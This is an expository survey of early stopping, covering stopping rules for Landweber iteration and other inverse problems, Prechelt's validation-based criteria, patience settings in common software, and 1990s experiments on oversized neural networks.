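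Underestimating the noise does more damage than overestimating it. With the original noise and τ = 1, an estimate of δ = 0.2 stops the iteration at step 3 with almost no loss of accuracy, while an estimate of 0.05 lets it run to step 37, where the error has risen to 0.31.

In Hanke, in *A Note on the Nonlinear Landweber Iteration*, the history of the rule begins with Morozov, whose 1966 paper proposed accepting a fit of about the size of the noise. Proving that this is safe took longer. One way is to show that every step before the stopping point brings the iterate closer to the truth. Write rₖ for the residual and e for the noise, and scale the equation so that no singular value exceeds 1. With a step size of 1, the squared distance from the true solution changes in one step by

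2⟨rₖ, e⟩ − ‖rₖ‖² − [‖rₖ‖² − ‖Kᵀrₖ‖²],

where ⟨rₖ, e⟩ is the inner product, which is at most δ‖rₖ‖. The bracket is never negative. Dropping it leaves a change of at most ‖rₖ‖(2δ − ‖rₖ‖), so the distance certainly shrinks while the residual is more than twice the noise level.

Defrise and De Mol used an argument of this kind in 1987, and Hanke suggests that it may have its roots in work by McCormick and Rodrigue from 1975. Its weakness is the factor of two, since the argument cannot justify any step once the residual is below 2δ. Tautenhahn and Hämarik removed the factor for linear problems in 1999 with a more careful estimate. The improvement comes from keeping the bracket, which is at least ‖rₖ₊₁‖². The change is then at most

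2‖rₖ‖(δ − ‖rₖ₊₁‖) − (‖rₖ‖ − ‖rₖ₊₁‖)²,

which is negative whenever the new residual is still above δ. In the example this guarantees that the first three steps help, because the residual after step 3 is 0.145. The fourth step also helped, but the theorem does not promise it.

### Nonlinear problems

Many measurements depend on the unknown in a nonlinear way. Working out how well each part of a rod conducts heat from its temperatures is one example. If F turns the unknown g into the data, Landweber's formula still makes sense with the slope of F at the current iterate in place of K:

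gₖ₊₁ = gₖ + F′(gₖ)ᵀ(f − F(gₖ)).

In *A convergence analysis of the Landweber iteration for nonlinear ill-posed problems*, Hanke, Neubauer and Scherzer (1995) proved that this iteration is stable and gave a stopping rule for it. Under suitable conditions, the error in the solution shrinks in proportion to the square root of the noise level, so cutting the noise to a quarter halves the error.

Their proof uses the discrepancy principle and requires F to be close to linear near the solution. The error of the linear approximation to F between two points must be at most a fraction η of the actual difference in F, with η below one half. The starting point must also be close enough to a solution. The constant τ must exceed 2(1 + η)/(1 − 2η), which is 2.75 for η = 0.1 and 14 for η = 0.4. With τ this large, the iteration stops well before it has recovered everything the data support.

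Hanke's later note applies the refined argument to this case and lowers the bound on τ. For η = 0.1 the bound drops from 2.75 to about 1.39, and it approaches 1 as the problem becomes linear. A smaller τ allows more steps, which bring the iterate closer to the solution. In practice η is usually unknown, even when there is a proof that it is small enough, so users choose τ by hand, commonly 1.1 or 2.

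### Random noise and the size of the residual

The proofs so far cover the worst case over all noise of size up to δ. Measurement errors are usually closer to independent random numbers, and Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017) list three differences between the two settings in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*. With random errors, the best achievable rates differ. The squared size of the noise grows in proportion to the number of measurements instead of staying fixed. Independent errors also partly cancel, which a worst-case analysis ignores.

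Let δ² now be the variance of the noise in each of n directions. Pure noise has an expected squared size of nδ², so this is the natural threshold for the squared residual. It also has a more useful meaning. For the truncated series,

expected squared residual = squared bias − variance + nδ²,

with bias and variance measured in the predictions Kg. When the expected squared residual equals nδ², the squared bias and the variance are equal. Stopping at this balance at most roughly doubles the smallest possible error. Any earlier step has at least as much squared bias, any later step has at least as much variance, and the total at the balance is twice either one. For Landweber's iteration the formula is slightly different, but Blanchard and colleagues show that the threshold nδ² still gives the best possible rates over a range of signals. They also prove, for a large class of signals, that the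 error in the solution itself stays within a constant factor of its value at the balance.

The rule fails when the best moment to stop comes very early. With n = 10,000 measurements, the threshold is 10,000δ², but the squared size of the noise varies by about 141δ² between datasets. In the truncated series, each added direction that contains only noise removes about δ² from the squared residual, so if the noise is 141δ² larger than expected, the rule adds about 141 useless directions before it stops. More generally, this happens when the best number of directions is well below √n, and no rule that decides step by step whether to stop can then match the best possible error.

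*EarlyStopping* (Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage remedy. The iteration first runs until the residual reaches the threshold. The user then picks, from the iterates computed so far, the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, which is a penalty for the variance the fit adds minus a reward for fitting the data. Stopping late then takes extra computation but no longer makes the estimate worse.

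The main argument for deciding at each iteration whether to stop is that it saves computation. Cross-validation and similar methods compute every iterate up to some maximum and then compare them. In one example in Ziebell and colleagues, more than 75% of that work would go to iterates past the best one. The data in an inverse problem also tend to be a single set of connected measurements, such as one scan, so setting some aside for validation can be impractical.

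Their Python package, also called EarlyStopping, was released in March 2025 and implements these rules for the truncated series, Landweber's iteration, the conjugate gradient method, boosting and regression trees. Until then, implementations were scattered across specialised packages. If users specify the true solution in a simulation, the package tracks the actual bias, variance and best stopping step alongside the rule's stopping step.

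### When nobody knows the noise level

When the noise is random, its level can be estimated from the data, because the weakest directions contain almost no signal and the spread of the measurements there is nearly all noise. But Bakushinskii showed that no stopping rule that uses only the data, without the noise level, can converge to the true solution for every possible form of noise, a result known as the Bakushinskii veto.

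The position record shows why. Suppose two exact records differ by a tiny, rapid oscillation but come from cars with quite different speeds. A rule that works for every form of noise must return the second car's speed from the second record, because that record contains no error. But the second record could also be a slightly noisy version of the first, and then the rule should return something close to the first car's speed. Without the noise level, the rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot be right in both.

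Several rules work well anyway for realistic noise. They estimate the total error with a quantity that anyone can compute from the iterates, and stop where it is smallest. Hubmer, Sherina and colleagues (2022), in *A Numerical Comparison of Some Heuristic Stopping Rules for Nonlinear Landweber Iteration*, compared four:

| Rule | Quantity to minimise over k |
|---|---|
| Heuristic discrepancy | √k · ‖rₖ‖ |
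| Hanke–Raus | k · ⟨r₂ₖ, rₖ⟩ |
| Quasi-optimality | ‖g₂ₖ − gₖ‖ |
| Simple L | ⟨gₖ, g₂ₖ − gₖ⟩ |

The first multiplies the residual, which falls with each step, by √k, which grows at the same rate as the bound on the noise. In the two-direction example, √k·‖rₖ‖ reaches a local minimum at step 6, where the error is 0.222, slightly above the best value of 0.212. The quantity then rises, but after a little over 400 steps it falls below that minimum and goes to zero, because the residual can vanish in a problem with finitely many directions. Users therefore have to set a maximum number of steps and look for a minimum within that range.

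These rules avoid the veto by excluding some kinds of noise. The noise must be irregular enough to have a substantial share in the weak directions, which lets a rule distinguish it from a smooth signal. For the first two rules, the condition is that for every small threshold t,

Σ (t/sᵢ)·eᵢ² over directions with sᵢ ≥ t is at most C · Σ eᵢ² over directions with sᵢ < t,

where eᵢ is the noise in direction i and C is a constant. The other two rules need a somewhat stricter version, but they generally give smaller errors when they work. Random noise satisfies the condition in many typical problems. It can fail when the singular values fall extremely fast, as in reconstructing an earlier temperature distribution from a later one, and also when they fall so slowly that the exact data are nearly as irregular as the noise.

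Hubmer and colleagues tested the four rules on nonlinear problems, where no theory covers them yet. All four tend to show a false minimum within the first few steps, which inexperienced users may mistake for the right one. In an integral-equation test with noise between 0.1% and 2%, the heuristic discrepancy and Hanke–Raus rules had no later minimum at the higher noise levels and so stopped at the false one, while quasi-optimality and simple L gave stable stopping points throughout. In estimating a diffusion coefficient, quasi-optimality and simple L did slightly better than the other two heuristics, and even slightly better than the discrepancy principle, which uses the known noise level.

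The ranking changed when the task was to estimate a material's stiffness from how it deforms. Simple L worked well at every noise level from 0.1% to 1%. Quasi-optimality failed at the higher levels but did very well at 0.5% and below, and the heuristic discrepancy and Hanke–Raus rules failed entirely. The discrepancy principle also did poorly at the higher noise levels. Hubmer and colleagues knew the noise exactly because they had added it themselves, but they had to guess the constant τ, and their cautious choice of 4 worked badly.

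## How a validation set decides when to stop

People who train neural networks rarely know how much noise their data contain, so they cannot stop when the training error reaches the noise level. But their data usually consist of many separate examples, so they can hold some out as a validation set and watch the error on those instead.

### The basic procedure

Prechelt sets out the textbook version in four steps:

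1. Split the training data into a training set and a validation set, for example two to one.
2. Train only on the training set, and measure the average error on the validation set from time to time, for example after every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than it was at the previous check.
4. Go back to the weights the network had at that previous check.

Step 4 requires only one saved copy of the weights, since each new best set can overwrite the old one. Saving takes little time because the program writes the copy only occasionally and never reads it during training (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, *Deep Learning*, 2016). Checking the validation set takes longer. Bengio's *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) advises training on at least as many examples between checks as the validation set holds, and ideally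 several times as many. The digit reader has 48,000 training images and 12,000 validation images, so it could be checked after every epoch.

A single training run tests every training length up to its last epoch, because the validation error can be measured after each one. Comparing ten sizes of hidden layer, by contrast, takes ten runs. Bengio therefore describes the number of training steps as a setting that people can tune with almost no extra computation. Early stopping also limits overfitting in networks that would otherwise overfit badly, which makes good and bad choices of the other settings look more alike. Bengio suggests turning it off when studying those settings one at a time.

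### A real validation curve

Step 3 works only if the validation error falls smoothly to a minimum and then rises. In Prechelt's example, a small network with two hidden layers of four units each learns to classify samples of glass. Its validation error has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, four of them lower than any earlier point. The first deep minimum comes at about epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205.

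The four-step procedure would probably have ended this run by epoch 50 or so. Little would have been lost, because the minimum at epoch 205 is only 1.1% lower than the one at epoch 45. Finding the later minimum, and being reasonably sure that nothing better followed, would have required training until about epoch 400. Prechelt estimates that this takes roughly seven times as long.

Part of the jaggedness in the validation error curve comes from the training algorithm, which takes steps of finite size, so a single step can change the network's predictions abruptly. The rest comes from measuring the error on a limited number of examples. The glass problem has only 214 examples in all, so a few validation examples that switch from right to wrong can shift the average.

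A rise in validation error may be the start of real overfitting or a passing bump, and the two cannot be told apart from the curve up to that point. Baldi and Chauvin had shown that the error curve of a linear network with n inputs and n outputs can have up to n local minima, and Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, adds that the situation is worse for networks with nonlinear layers. The only feature Prechelt found common to all the curves was that the first local minimum and the later ones do not differ hugely in height, although they may lie far apart in time. A stopping criterion therefore mostly trades training time against a small gain in accuracy.

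### Three families of stopping criteria

Prechelt defined three families of criteria that tolerate bumps in different ways. Write V(t) for the validation error after epoch t and V_min(t) for the lowest validation error up to that epoch. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest so far:

GL(t) = 100 · [V(t)/V_min(t) − 1].

The criterion GLα stops training after the first epoch at which GL(t) exceeds α. GL2, for example, stops training once the validation error is more than 2% above its lowest value so far.

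The second family also looks at the training error. Prechelt divides training into strips of k epochs, with k = 5 throughout his study, and measures progress over the latest strip as

Pₖ(t) = 1000 · [(average training error in the strip)/(lowest training error in the strip) − 1].

If the training error is falling fast, the average over five epochs lies well above the lowest value and Pₖ is large. If the training error is almost flat, the two nearly coincide and Pₖ is close to zero. The criterion PQα stops at the end of the first strip for which

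GL(t)/Pₖ(t) > α.

PQ uses the slowing of training as a sign that overfitting is near. A rise in validation error has a good chance of reversing while the training error is still dropping quickly, and is more likely to be permanent once training has slowed. A slowdown alone doesn't trigger a stop, because if there is plenty of signal still to learn, as in the example with the swapped weights, the validation error keeps falling and GL and the quotient both stay at zero.

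Pₖ is also large when the training error jumps up and down. Prechelt intended this, because many training algorithms occasionally take a step that is too large and then recover.

The third family ignores the size of a rise and counts how long it lasts. UPs stops when the validation error has increased in s successive strips:

V(t) > V(t − k) > V(t − 2k) > … > V(t − sk).

UP1 is the four-step procedure with a check every five epochs. UP also suits pruning because it compares each check only with the one before. Removing weights can push the error far above its old minimum for a long time, which would trigger GL at once.

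None of the three criteria is certain to stop training. Prechelt therefore ended every run after 3,000 epochs or when P₅ fell below 0.1, whichever came first. P₅ falls below 0.1 when the average training error in a strip is less than 0.01% above the lowest in that strip, so this limit responds only to the slow-down in training. Whichever criterion ends the run, the result is the weights with the lowest validation error so far.

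### One error sequence, three stopping points

The invented run below shows how the families differ. The training columns give the average and lowest training error in each strip of five epochs.

| Epoch | Average training error | Lowest training error | Validation error | GL (%) | P₅ (‰) | GL/P₅ | Rises in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5850 | 0.4500 | 0.500 | 0 | 300 | 0 | – |
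| 10 | 0.3850 | 0.3500 | 0.400 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.3150 | 0.3000 | 0.410 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2860 | 0.2750 | 0.360 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.2621 | 0.2600 | 0.350 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.2588 | 0.2580 | 0.357 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.2568 | 0.2560 | 0.346 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2548 | 0.2540 | 0.350 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 45 | 0.2528 | 0.2520 | 0.360 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.27 | 2 |

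GL2 stops at epoch 15 because the validation error is 2.5% above its minimum, which exceeds the rule's limit. It returns the weights from epoch 10, with a validation error of 0.400. PQ0.5 continues past epoch 15 because training is still making fast progress, and the validation error would have to be 25% above its minimum to trigger the rule. By epoch 30, progress has fallen to 3.1 and a rise of 2.0% is enough, so PQ0.5 stops and returns the weights from epoch 25, with an error of 0.350. UP2 stops at epoch 45, after two rises in a row, and returns the weights from epoch 35, with an error of 0.346.

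The criteria stop this run at three different points, after 15, 30 and 45 epochs. Training for 30 epochs instead of 15 doubles the training time and cuts the error by an eighth. The last 15 epochs cut it by only another 1.1%. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of family. GL3 would have passed over the bump at epoch 15 and stopped at epoch 45, with the same result as UP2.

### Prechelt's comparison of 14 criteria

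Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria on 12 problems from Proben1, a benchmark collection he had assembled from real applications. Nine were classification tasks and three required the network to predict numbers. The problems had 8 to 120 inputs and 214 to 7,200 examples. He split each problem into training, validation and test data (50%, 25% and 25%) in three different ways, which gave 36 datasets. On each dataset he trained 12 network layouts three times each, for a total of 1,296 runs. The layouts ranged from a single hidden layer of two units to two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units.

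All runs used RPROP, a fast variant of backpropagation that updates the weights once per epoch and works without tuning. Prechelt chose it partly to avoid the common mistake of tuning the training settings on the test error. He also applied all 14 criteria to every run, recording where each would have stopped, so that no criterion could benefit from luckier starting weights. This produced 18,144 results, of which 270 came from runs that reached the limit of 3,000 epochs before the criterion was met.

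The table gives the averages, ordered by training time. Time and test error are relative to GL2. The fourth column shows how long training continued after the best epoch, as a share of the time needed to reach it. The last column shows how often each criterion reached the lowest validation error of all 14 criteria in the same run.

| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Training after the best epoch | Found the run's best |
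|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 28% | 59% |
| GL1 | 0.82 | 1.010 | 31% | 68% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 51% | 72% |
| UP3 | 1.26 | 1.003 | 42% | 63% |
| PQ0.5 | 1.33 | 1.002 | 66% | 66% |
| GL3 | 1.45 | 0.994 | 71% | 75% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 60% | 67% |
| PQ0.75 | 1.61 | 0.998 | 86% | 68% |
| PQ1 | 1.80 | 0.994 | 104% | 70% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 116% | 77% |
| UP6 | 2.38 | 0.990 | 113% | 74% |
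| PQ2 | 2.51 | 0.990 | 164% | 77% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 214% | 80% |
| UP8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 182% | 76% |

Replacing the fastest criterion, UP2, with the slow PQ3 lowers test error from 1.024 to 0.988, or about 4% in Prechelt's rounding, but training takes four times as long. Most of that gain comes from moving from UP2 to GL2, which removes more than 2% of the error and takes about 30% more time. Moving from GL2 to PQ3 removes another 1.2% but triples the time. Prechelt's first recommendation is therefore to use a fast criterion unless a few per cent of accuracy is worth a large increase in training time.

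He also suggests the GL family for someone who plans several runs and will keep the best network, because it is the most likely to find a run's best result for the time it takes. For a single run he suggests UP, or PQ if the network hardly overfits. PQ is mainly for very small networks, whose validation error gives little warning, so the slowing of training adds useful information.

The evidence for preferring UP in single runs is weak. Prechelt computed each average twice, once relative to GL2 and once relative to the best criterion of each run, and the two versions can disagree. Relative to GL2, GL3 is faster and more accurate than UP4. Relative to each run's best criterion, GL3 is slower than UP4 (1.55 against 1.24) and less accurate (1.025 against 1.020). Differences that change sign with the baseline are too small to guide a choice, and Prechelt writes that any systematic differences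 between the families are insignificant.

The averages also hide large differences between problems. Slow criteria made training time less predictable but the quality of the result more predictable. All the GL criteria did badly on the building problem, where Prechelt had split one of the datasets in chronological order instead of at random. The slower UP and PQ criteria did well on it. GL criteria may therefore be a poor choice when validation examples come from a later period than the training examples, as they often do in forecasting.

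The study compares stopping criteria only with one another, not with training to convergence or with other remedies such as weight decay, so the 4% does not measure how much early stopping itself helps. The figures of 59% to 80% are also limited, because a run's "best" result is the best that any of the 14 criteria reached, and a lower minimum after the last of them had stopped would not count. To get the lowest possible error regardless of training time, Prechelt suggests a more extreme criterion, such as GL50, or stopping only when criteria from all three families agree.

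He expected the pattern to hold for other training algorithms and for problems of similar size, but called this speculation. The largest network in the study had 32 hidden units.

### Patience

Current software mostly uses a simpler rule related to UP. Keras, a widely used neural network library, counts the epochs since a chosen quantity, by default the validation loss, last reached a new best value. Training stops when this count reaches a set number called the patience.

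UP stops training after the error rises at several checks in a row, whereas patience stops it after several checks without a new minimum. Suppose the validation error reaches 0.346 and then goes to 0.360, 0.355 and 0.352. Training continues under UP2, because the error rose only once. A patience of two checks stops training at 0.355. Any s successive rises are also s checks without a new minimum, so a patience of s never stops later than UPs.

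Bengio credits the idea of patience to the Deep Learning Tutorials, a set of online lessons that defined it slightly differently, as a minimum number of training examples to process after the best point so far, initially 10,000. Every new minimum extended it, either by a fixed amount or in proportion to the training time so far. With a factor of two, the glass network would have trained until at least epoch 90 after its minimum at epoch 45, and until at least epoch 410 after the one at epoch 205. A proportional rule suits curves like this one, whose later minima may be further apart. Bengio also says that a new minimum should ideally count only if the improvement is statistically significant, given the size of the validation set.

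Most programs offer a cruder version of that test. Keras lets the user set the smallest change that counts as an improvement and the number of epochs to wait before checking for one. The equivalent setting in the Wolfram Language, *TrainingStoppingCriterion*, also accepts a relative change, such as 1% of the best value so far. A relative change is easier to choose when the user does not know in advance how large the loss will be.

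The defaults differ in ways that can change results. Keras has a default patience of 0, which stops training at the first epoch without improvement, as a patience of 1 does. On the glass problem this would be no better than the four-step procedure. Keras also keeps the final weights unless the user asks for the best ones, so with a patience of 20 the user gets weights from 20 epochs past the minimum, the part of the curve early stopping is meant to avoid. Wolfram returns the best network whatever the patience, and *path_boost* (2026), a package that builds a predictor by adding one small correction at a time, restores the best version by default.

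The unit of patience varies too. The source code of Lightning AI's PyTorch library defines patience as a number of checks, so a patience of 3 means 15 epochs if the program validates every fifth epoch. If a Wolfram Language user supplies no validation set, the program issues a warning and monitors the training set instead, which can reveal that learning has slowed down but not that the network is overfitting.

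### What stopping adds to choosing

If the program restores the best weights, training for too long only wastes computation. Schmidt-Thieme's lecture slides, *Regularization for Deep Learning*, conclude that early stopping is a complete search over the number of training steps, and that patience is merely a way to make the search practical. On this view, a rule with less patience can only lose accuracy. Prechelt's study could not show how much, because it compared each run only with other stopping criteria.

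In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks for a fixed number of epochs and recorded the validation and test scores after each one. They then compared picking the epoch with the best validation score in the whole run with picking the best one before a patience of 20 epochs ran out. For each choice, they measured how far the test score fell short of the best test score at any epoch. They used one-hidden-layer networks, trained for up to 20,000 epochs, on 26 tabular datasets, and ResNet-50, a standard deep network, on two image collections.

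On the tabular data, stopping usually made the bad cases worse and changed which quantity was best to monitor. For example, some networks were trained on cross-entropy but scored on macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. With the whole run available, monitoring macro-F1 worked best, and the shortfall exceeded 17% in only one case in twenty. With a patience of 20, the shortfall exceeded 43% in one case in twenty. When validation cross-entropy was monitored instead, these figures were 31% for the whole run and 34% with patience, so it was worse for choosing an epoch from the whole run but better for deciding when to stop.

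A likely reason is that scores based on right and wrong answers change in jumps. The smallest dataset has 1,000 examples, which leaves about 135 for validation, so validation accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. It can easily stay the same for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and Apicella and colleagues count a tie as no improvement. Cross-entropy changes whenever any probability changes, so it reflects slow progress that leaves accuracy unchanged.

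Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness on images. When ResNet-50 trained on cross-entropy, choosing the epoch with the lowest validation cross-entropy gave an accuracy shortfall above 18% in one case in twenty. The figure was the same with and without early stopping, so the problem was the metric rather than the patience setting. Choosing by validation accuracy cut the figure to 1.8% when training ran to the end and 3.0% when it stopped early. Average loss can rise while accuracy holds steady or improves, because a few examples with very large losses can dominate the average. If the network's probability for the correct class of one image drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss on that image doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but accuracy doesn't change because the image was already misclassified.

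These shortfalls somewhat overstate the harm from stopping early. The benchmark is the best test score picked with hindsight, which includes some luck, and no rule that uses only validation data could match it every time. The tests also used a single patience value of 20 epochs, which is very short next to a limit of 20,000. A longer patience would presumably narrow the gap between the two methods, but the study does not show by how much.

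### Retraining on all the data

The network isn't trained on the validation examples during this procedure. Prechelt withheld them in his experiments to get clean comparisons, but he called this a waste of data in a real application. For real applications, he advises working out a reasonable stopping time, adding the validation examples to the training set, and training again from scratch.

The new run has no validation set, so its length must come from the old one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this length can be copied in either steps or epochs. Suppose the digit reader did best after eight epochs. With 48,000 images and batches of 128, that was 3,000 steps. On all 60,000 images, 3,000 steps make only 6.4 epochs, while eight epochs take 3,750 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues know of no good way to decide between the two.

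For least squares, the formulas given earlier at least bracket the answer. Along a single direction, gradient flow reaches the best filter factor at the training time

T = (1/s) · ln(1 + s·w*²/v).

With a fixed learning rate, T is proportional to the number of steps. Training on 25% more examples divides the noise variance v by 1.25. If the signal in a direction is weak compared with the noise, the logarithm is nearly proportional to s·w*²/v, so the best number of steps grows by almost 25% and the best number of epochs stays about the same. If the signal is much stronger than the noise, the logarithm barely changes, and neither does the best number of steps. In the two-direction example, the best time grows by 5% in the strong direction and by 24% in the weak one. Matching epochs is therefore the better guess when the data are very noisy, and matching steps is better when they are nearly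 clean. For a deep network this is only a rough guide.

Goodfellow and colleagues also describe a method that takes less computation because it doesn't retrain from scratch. It keeps the weights from the first run and continues training on all the data until the average loss on the former validation examples falls below the training loss at the point where the first run stopped. The loss on those examples may never get that low, so the user still has to set a maximum number of epochs.

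## What experiments with backpropagation-trained networks found

While Prechelt compared stopping criteria, other researchers in the 1990s tested how much early stopping helps. They compared networks whose training was stopped early with networks trained to the end, smaller networks, and networks with a penalty on their weights.

Around 1990, people usually guarded against overfitting by keeping networks small. Bernard Widrow, an early researcher on adaptive networks, recommended ten training examples for every weight, advice nicknamed "Uncle Bernie's Rule". Early stopping offered a way to train networks with far fewer examples per weight.

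### Stopping in place of a small network

Morgan and Bourlard (1990), in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, built a task that large networks should overfit. They scattered 64 points at random in a four-dimensional box and arbitrarily assigned four to each of 16 classes. They made the training and test sets by adding separate random noise to these points. They trained networks with 4 to 128 hidden units for 10,000 passes through the data and measured test accuracy, which would be about 6% by guessing, every 100 passes.

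The table shows test accuracy when the range of the noise was half the range of the points. The second column compares the number of weights with the 256 numbers in the training inputs.

| Hidden units | Weights per input number | After 2,000 passes | After 5,000 | After 10,000 | Training accuracy after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 25.6% | 32.2% | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 33.4% | 33.6% | 29.4% | 78.3% |
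| 64 | 5.0 | 36.1% | 40.8% | 33.6% | 86.9% |
| 128 | 10.0 | 34.5% | 40.5% | 28.1% | 91.1% |

After 5,000 passes, the two largest networks were the best, although they had five and ten times as many weights as training values. After another 5,000 passes, the largest network's result had fallen by 12 percentage points. Larger networks did worse when the noise was as large as the range of the points. The best result was then 24.7%, from a network with 8 hidden units after 2,000 passes, while the network with 128 units reached 17.7% after the same number of passes. Differences of 3 points were statistically significant, so on the noisiest data early stopping reduced the disadvantage of an oversized network but did not eliminate it.

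Morgan and Bourlard also trained networks to recognise German phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from recordings of a single speaker. They had 26,767 training patterns and about as many test patterns. They lowered the learning rate whenever accuracy on the test set fell, and stopped when it no longer improved. Accuracy was 54.2% with five hidden units, 62.7% with 20 and 59.6% with 200, so a tenfold increase in weights from 20 units to 200 lowered it by 3.1 points. Every network stopped early, so the results show how little size mattered with early stopping, but not how much early stopping improved accuracy. Choosing the stopping point on the test set also biases the measured accuracy upward, but when Morgan and Bourlard repeated the procedure with a separate third set of data, the two accuracies did not differ significantly.

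### Oversized networks that found better solutions

Large networks sometimes did better even without a validation set. In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) trained "student" networks on data produced by a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights. A student with at least 10 hidden units could in principle copy the teacher exactly and reach zero training error. They trained students with 10 to 50 hidden units, ten times each, for 500,000 updates, each on one example.

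No student reached zero error. With 2,000 or 20,000 training examples, students with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error on both training and test data. With 200 examples, students with 30 hidden units did best on test data, but every size predicted poorly, and networks smaller than the teacher did even worse.

Their real-data example was a classifier trained to recognise ten people from five photographs of each. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or about 364 per training image. The largest had the lowest error on both training and test images, and training all the networks for twice as long barely changed the results.

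Lawrence and colleagues favour the explanation that extra weights give gradient descent more ways around flat regions and poor local minima, which makes a large network easier to train and has little to do with noise. If that is right, the large network's advantage should shrink when someone restarts the small network many times and keeps the best run. Their results point that way, since with 20,000 examples the larger networks led by less when they compared the best runs instead of the averages. They also warn against concluding that oversized networks are always preferable. The limit on updates was also a crude form of early stopping, because it ended each run while training error could still be reduced.

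### Seven tasks and up to 800 hidden units

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) tested network size and early stopping together on a wider range of tasks. The tasks were pronouncing English text (NETtalk), deciding whether the number of ones in a string of 7 or 12 bits is odd, controlling a robot arm, two problems with sonar readings from a robot in a hallway, and steering a car from camera images. Only some of the tasks contained noise. Caruana and colleagues used only 100 to 1,000 training points to make overfitting possible. Their networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights.

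On four of the seven tasks, the largest networks did no worse than smaller ones. On the sonar and steering tasks they did worse, but the difference was so small that it took many runs to reach statistical significance. A network slightly too small usually lost more accuracy than one far too large. Small networks also needed early stopping, because some of them overfitted considerably on NETtalk when training continued.

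To find out why size mattered so little, Caruana and colleagues compared what networks of different sizes had learned. They trained NETtalk networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved each one at the epoch where it did best on a large test set. Then they trained a network with 800 units and, after every epoch, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. By this measure, two networks are similar if they make the same predictions, even if their weights are very different.

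During training, the large network came closest first to the best 10-unit network, then to the best 25-unit network, then to the best 50-unit network, and so on. At its closest, its squared difference from the smaller networks was about 200 to 400, while the networks' error against the correct answers was about 1,600, so the networks were much closer to one another than to the correct answers. Stopping the large network at the right moment therefore gives roughly the same result as training a well-chosen small network.

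Caruana and colleagues attribute this sequence to the starting weights. Training begins with small weights, and large ones can develop only after many updates. A network with small weights responds almost linearly to its inputs, so it learns simple functions before complicated ones. They cite Bartlett's theoretical result that the number of examples needed to avoid overfitting depends on the size of the weights and the number of layers, not on the number of weights. They also cite Weigend's experimental finding that networks learn a problem's eigenvectors one after another, which matches the order of singular directions in least squares.

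The experiment used a large test set to choose the epoch, so the saved networks are the best anyone could have picked. Choosing with a small validation set would work less well. The experiment shows that good stopping points exist for oversized networks, but not how reliably a practitioner with 100 examples would find them.

### Conjugate gradient

How well a network tolerates extra weights depends on the training algorithm. Conjugate gradient is faster than gradient descent. It combines each new gradient with the previous step's direction so that later steps do not undo earlier ones, and it adjusts the length of each step to the shape of the loss.

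Caruana and colleagues compared backpropagation with conjugate gradient on a noisy curve. The left half was a gentle wave with five data points, and the right half was a wave of three times the frequency with 15 points. Polynomials could not fit both halves. One of order 6 fitted the left half but missed much of the right, and one of order 10 followed the right half but overfitted the left. Backpropagation with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves well. Across ten trials of each method, conjugate gradient reached lower training error than backpropagation but overfitted significantly, even at its best network size. Once a network was large enough to follow the high-frequency half, conjugate gradient often overfitted the gentle half.

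This agrees with how the two methods behave on least squares. In the two-direction worked example from the section on gradient descent, conjugate gradient fits nearly all of the strong direction in one step, with an expected weight error of about 0.05. Its second step reaches the full solution, where the error is 1.01. Gradient descent takes more than a thousand steps to get that far, and for dozens of them the error stays close to its minimum. Conjugate gradient passes the good solutions so quickly that a stopping rule has little chance of stopping at one. Tal had seen something similar with his faster version of steepest descent.

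Conjugate gradient can still work with early stopping. The comparison on the two-part curve did not include a validation set, so it shows what happens when conjugate gradient training continues too long. *Summary and Discussion*, a page from the manual for the MATLAB package Neural Network Toolbox, warns against using early stopping with an algorithm that converges too rapidly, and suggests settings that slow the package's fastest algorithm. It also reports that a scaled version of conjugate gradient usually works well with early stopping, as does RPROP, the algorithm that Prechelt used.

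Reed and Marks (1999) argue in *Neural Smithing* that some predictions of how well a network will generalise can be too pessimistic. These predictions use only fixed properties, such as the network's size, and assume that training will find a solution whenever one exists, but gradient descent that stops early explores only part of what a large network can represent.

### Forecasting and weight elimination

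Researchers tested these methods on financial data that were almost all noise. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1991), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, tried to predict Tuesday's change in the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar from data up to Monday. The network had 61 inputs and five hidden units, and was trained on 501 examples from 1975 to 1984. The two test sets had 87 examples from before that period and 128 from after it.

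Their remedy, weight elimination, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ (w/w₀)² / [1 + (w/w₀)²],

where the sum runs over all weights and w₀ sets the scale. A weight much smaller than w₀ costs almost nothing. A weight much larger than w₀ costs about λ, however large it is, so the penalty roughly counts the weights in use. Ordinary weight decay is the special case of a very large w₀.

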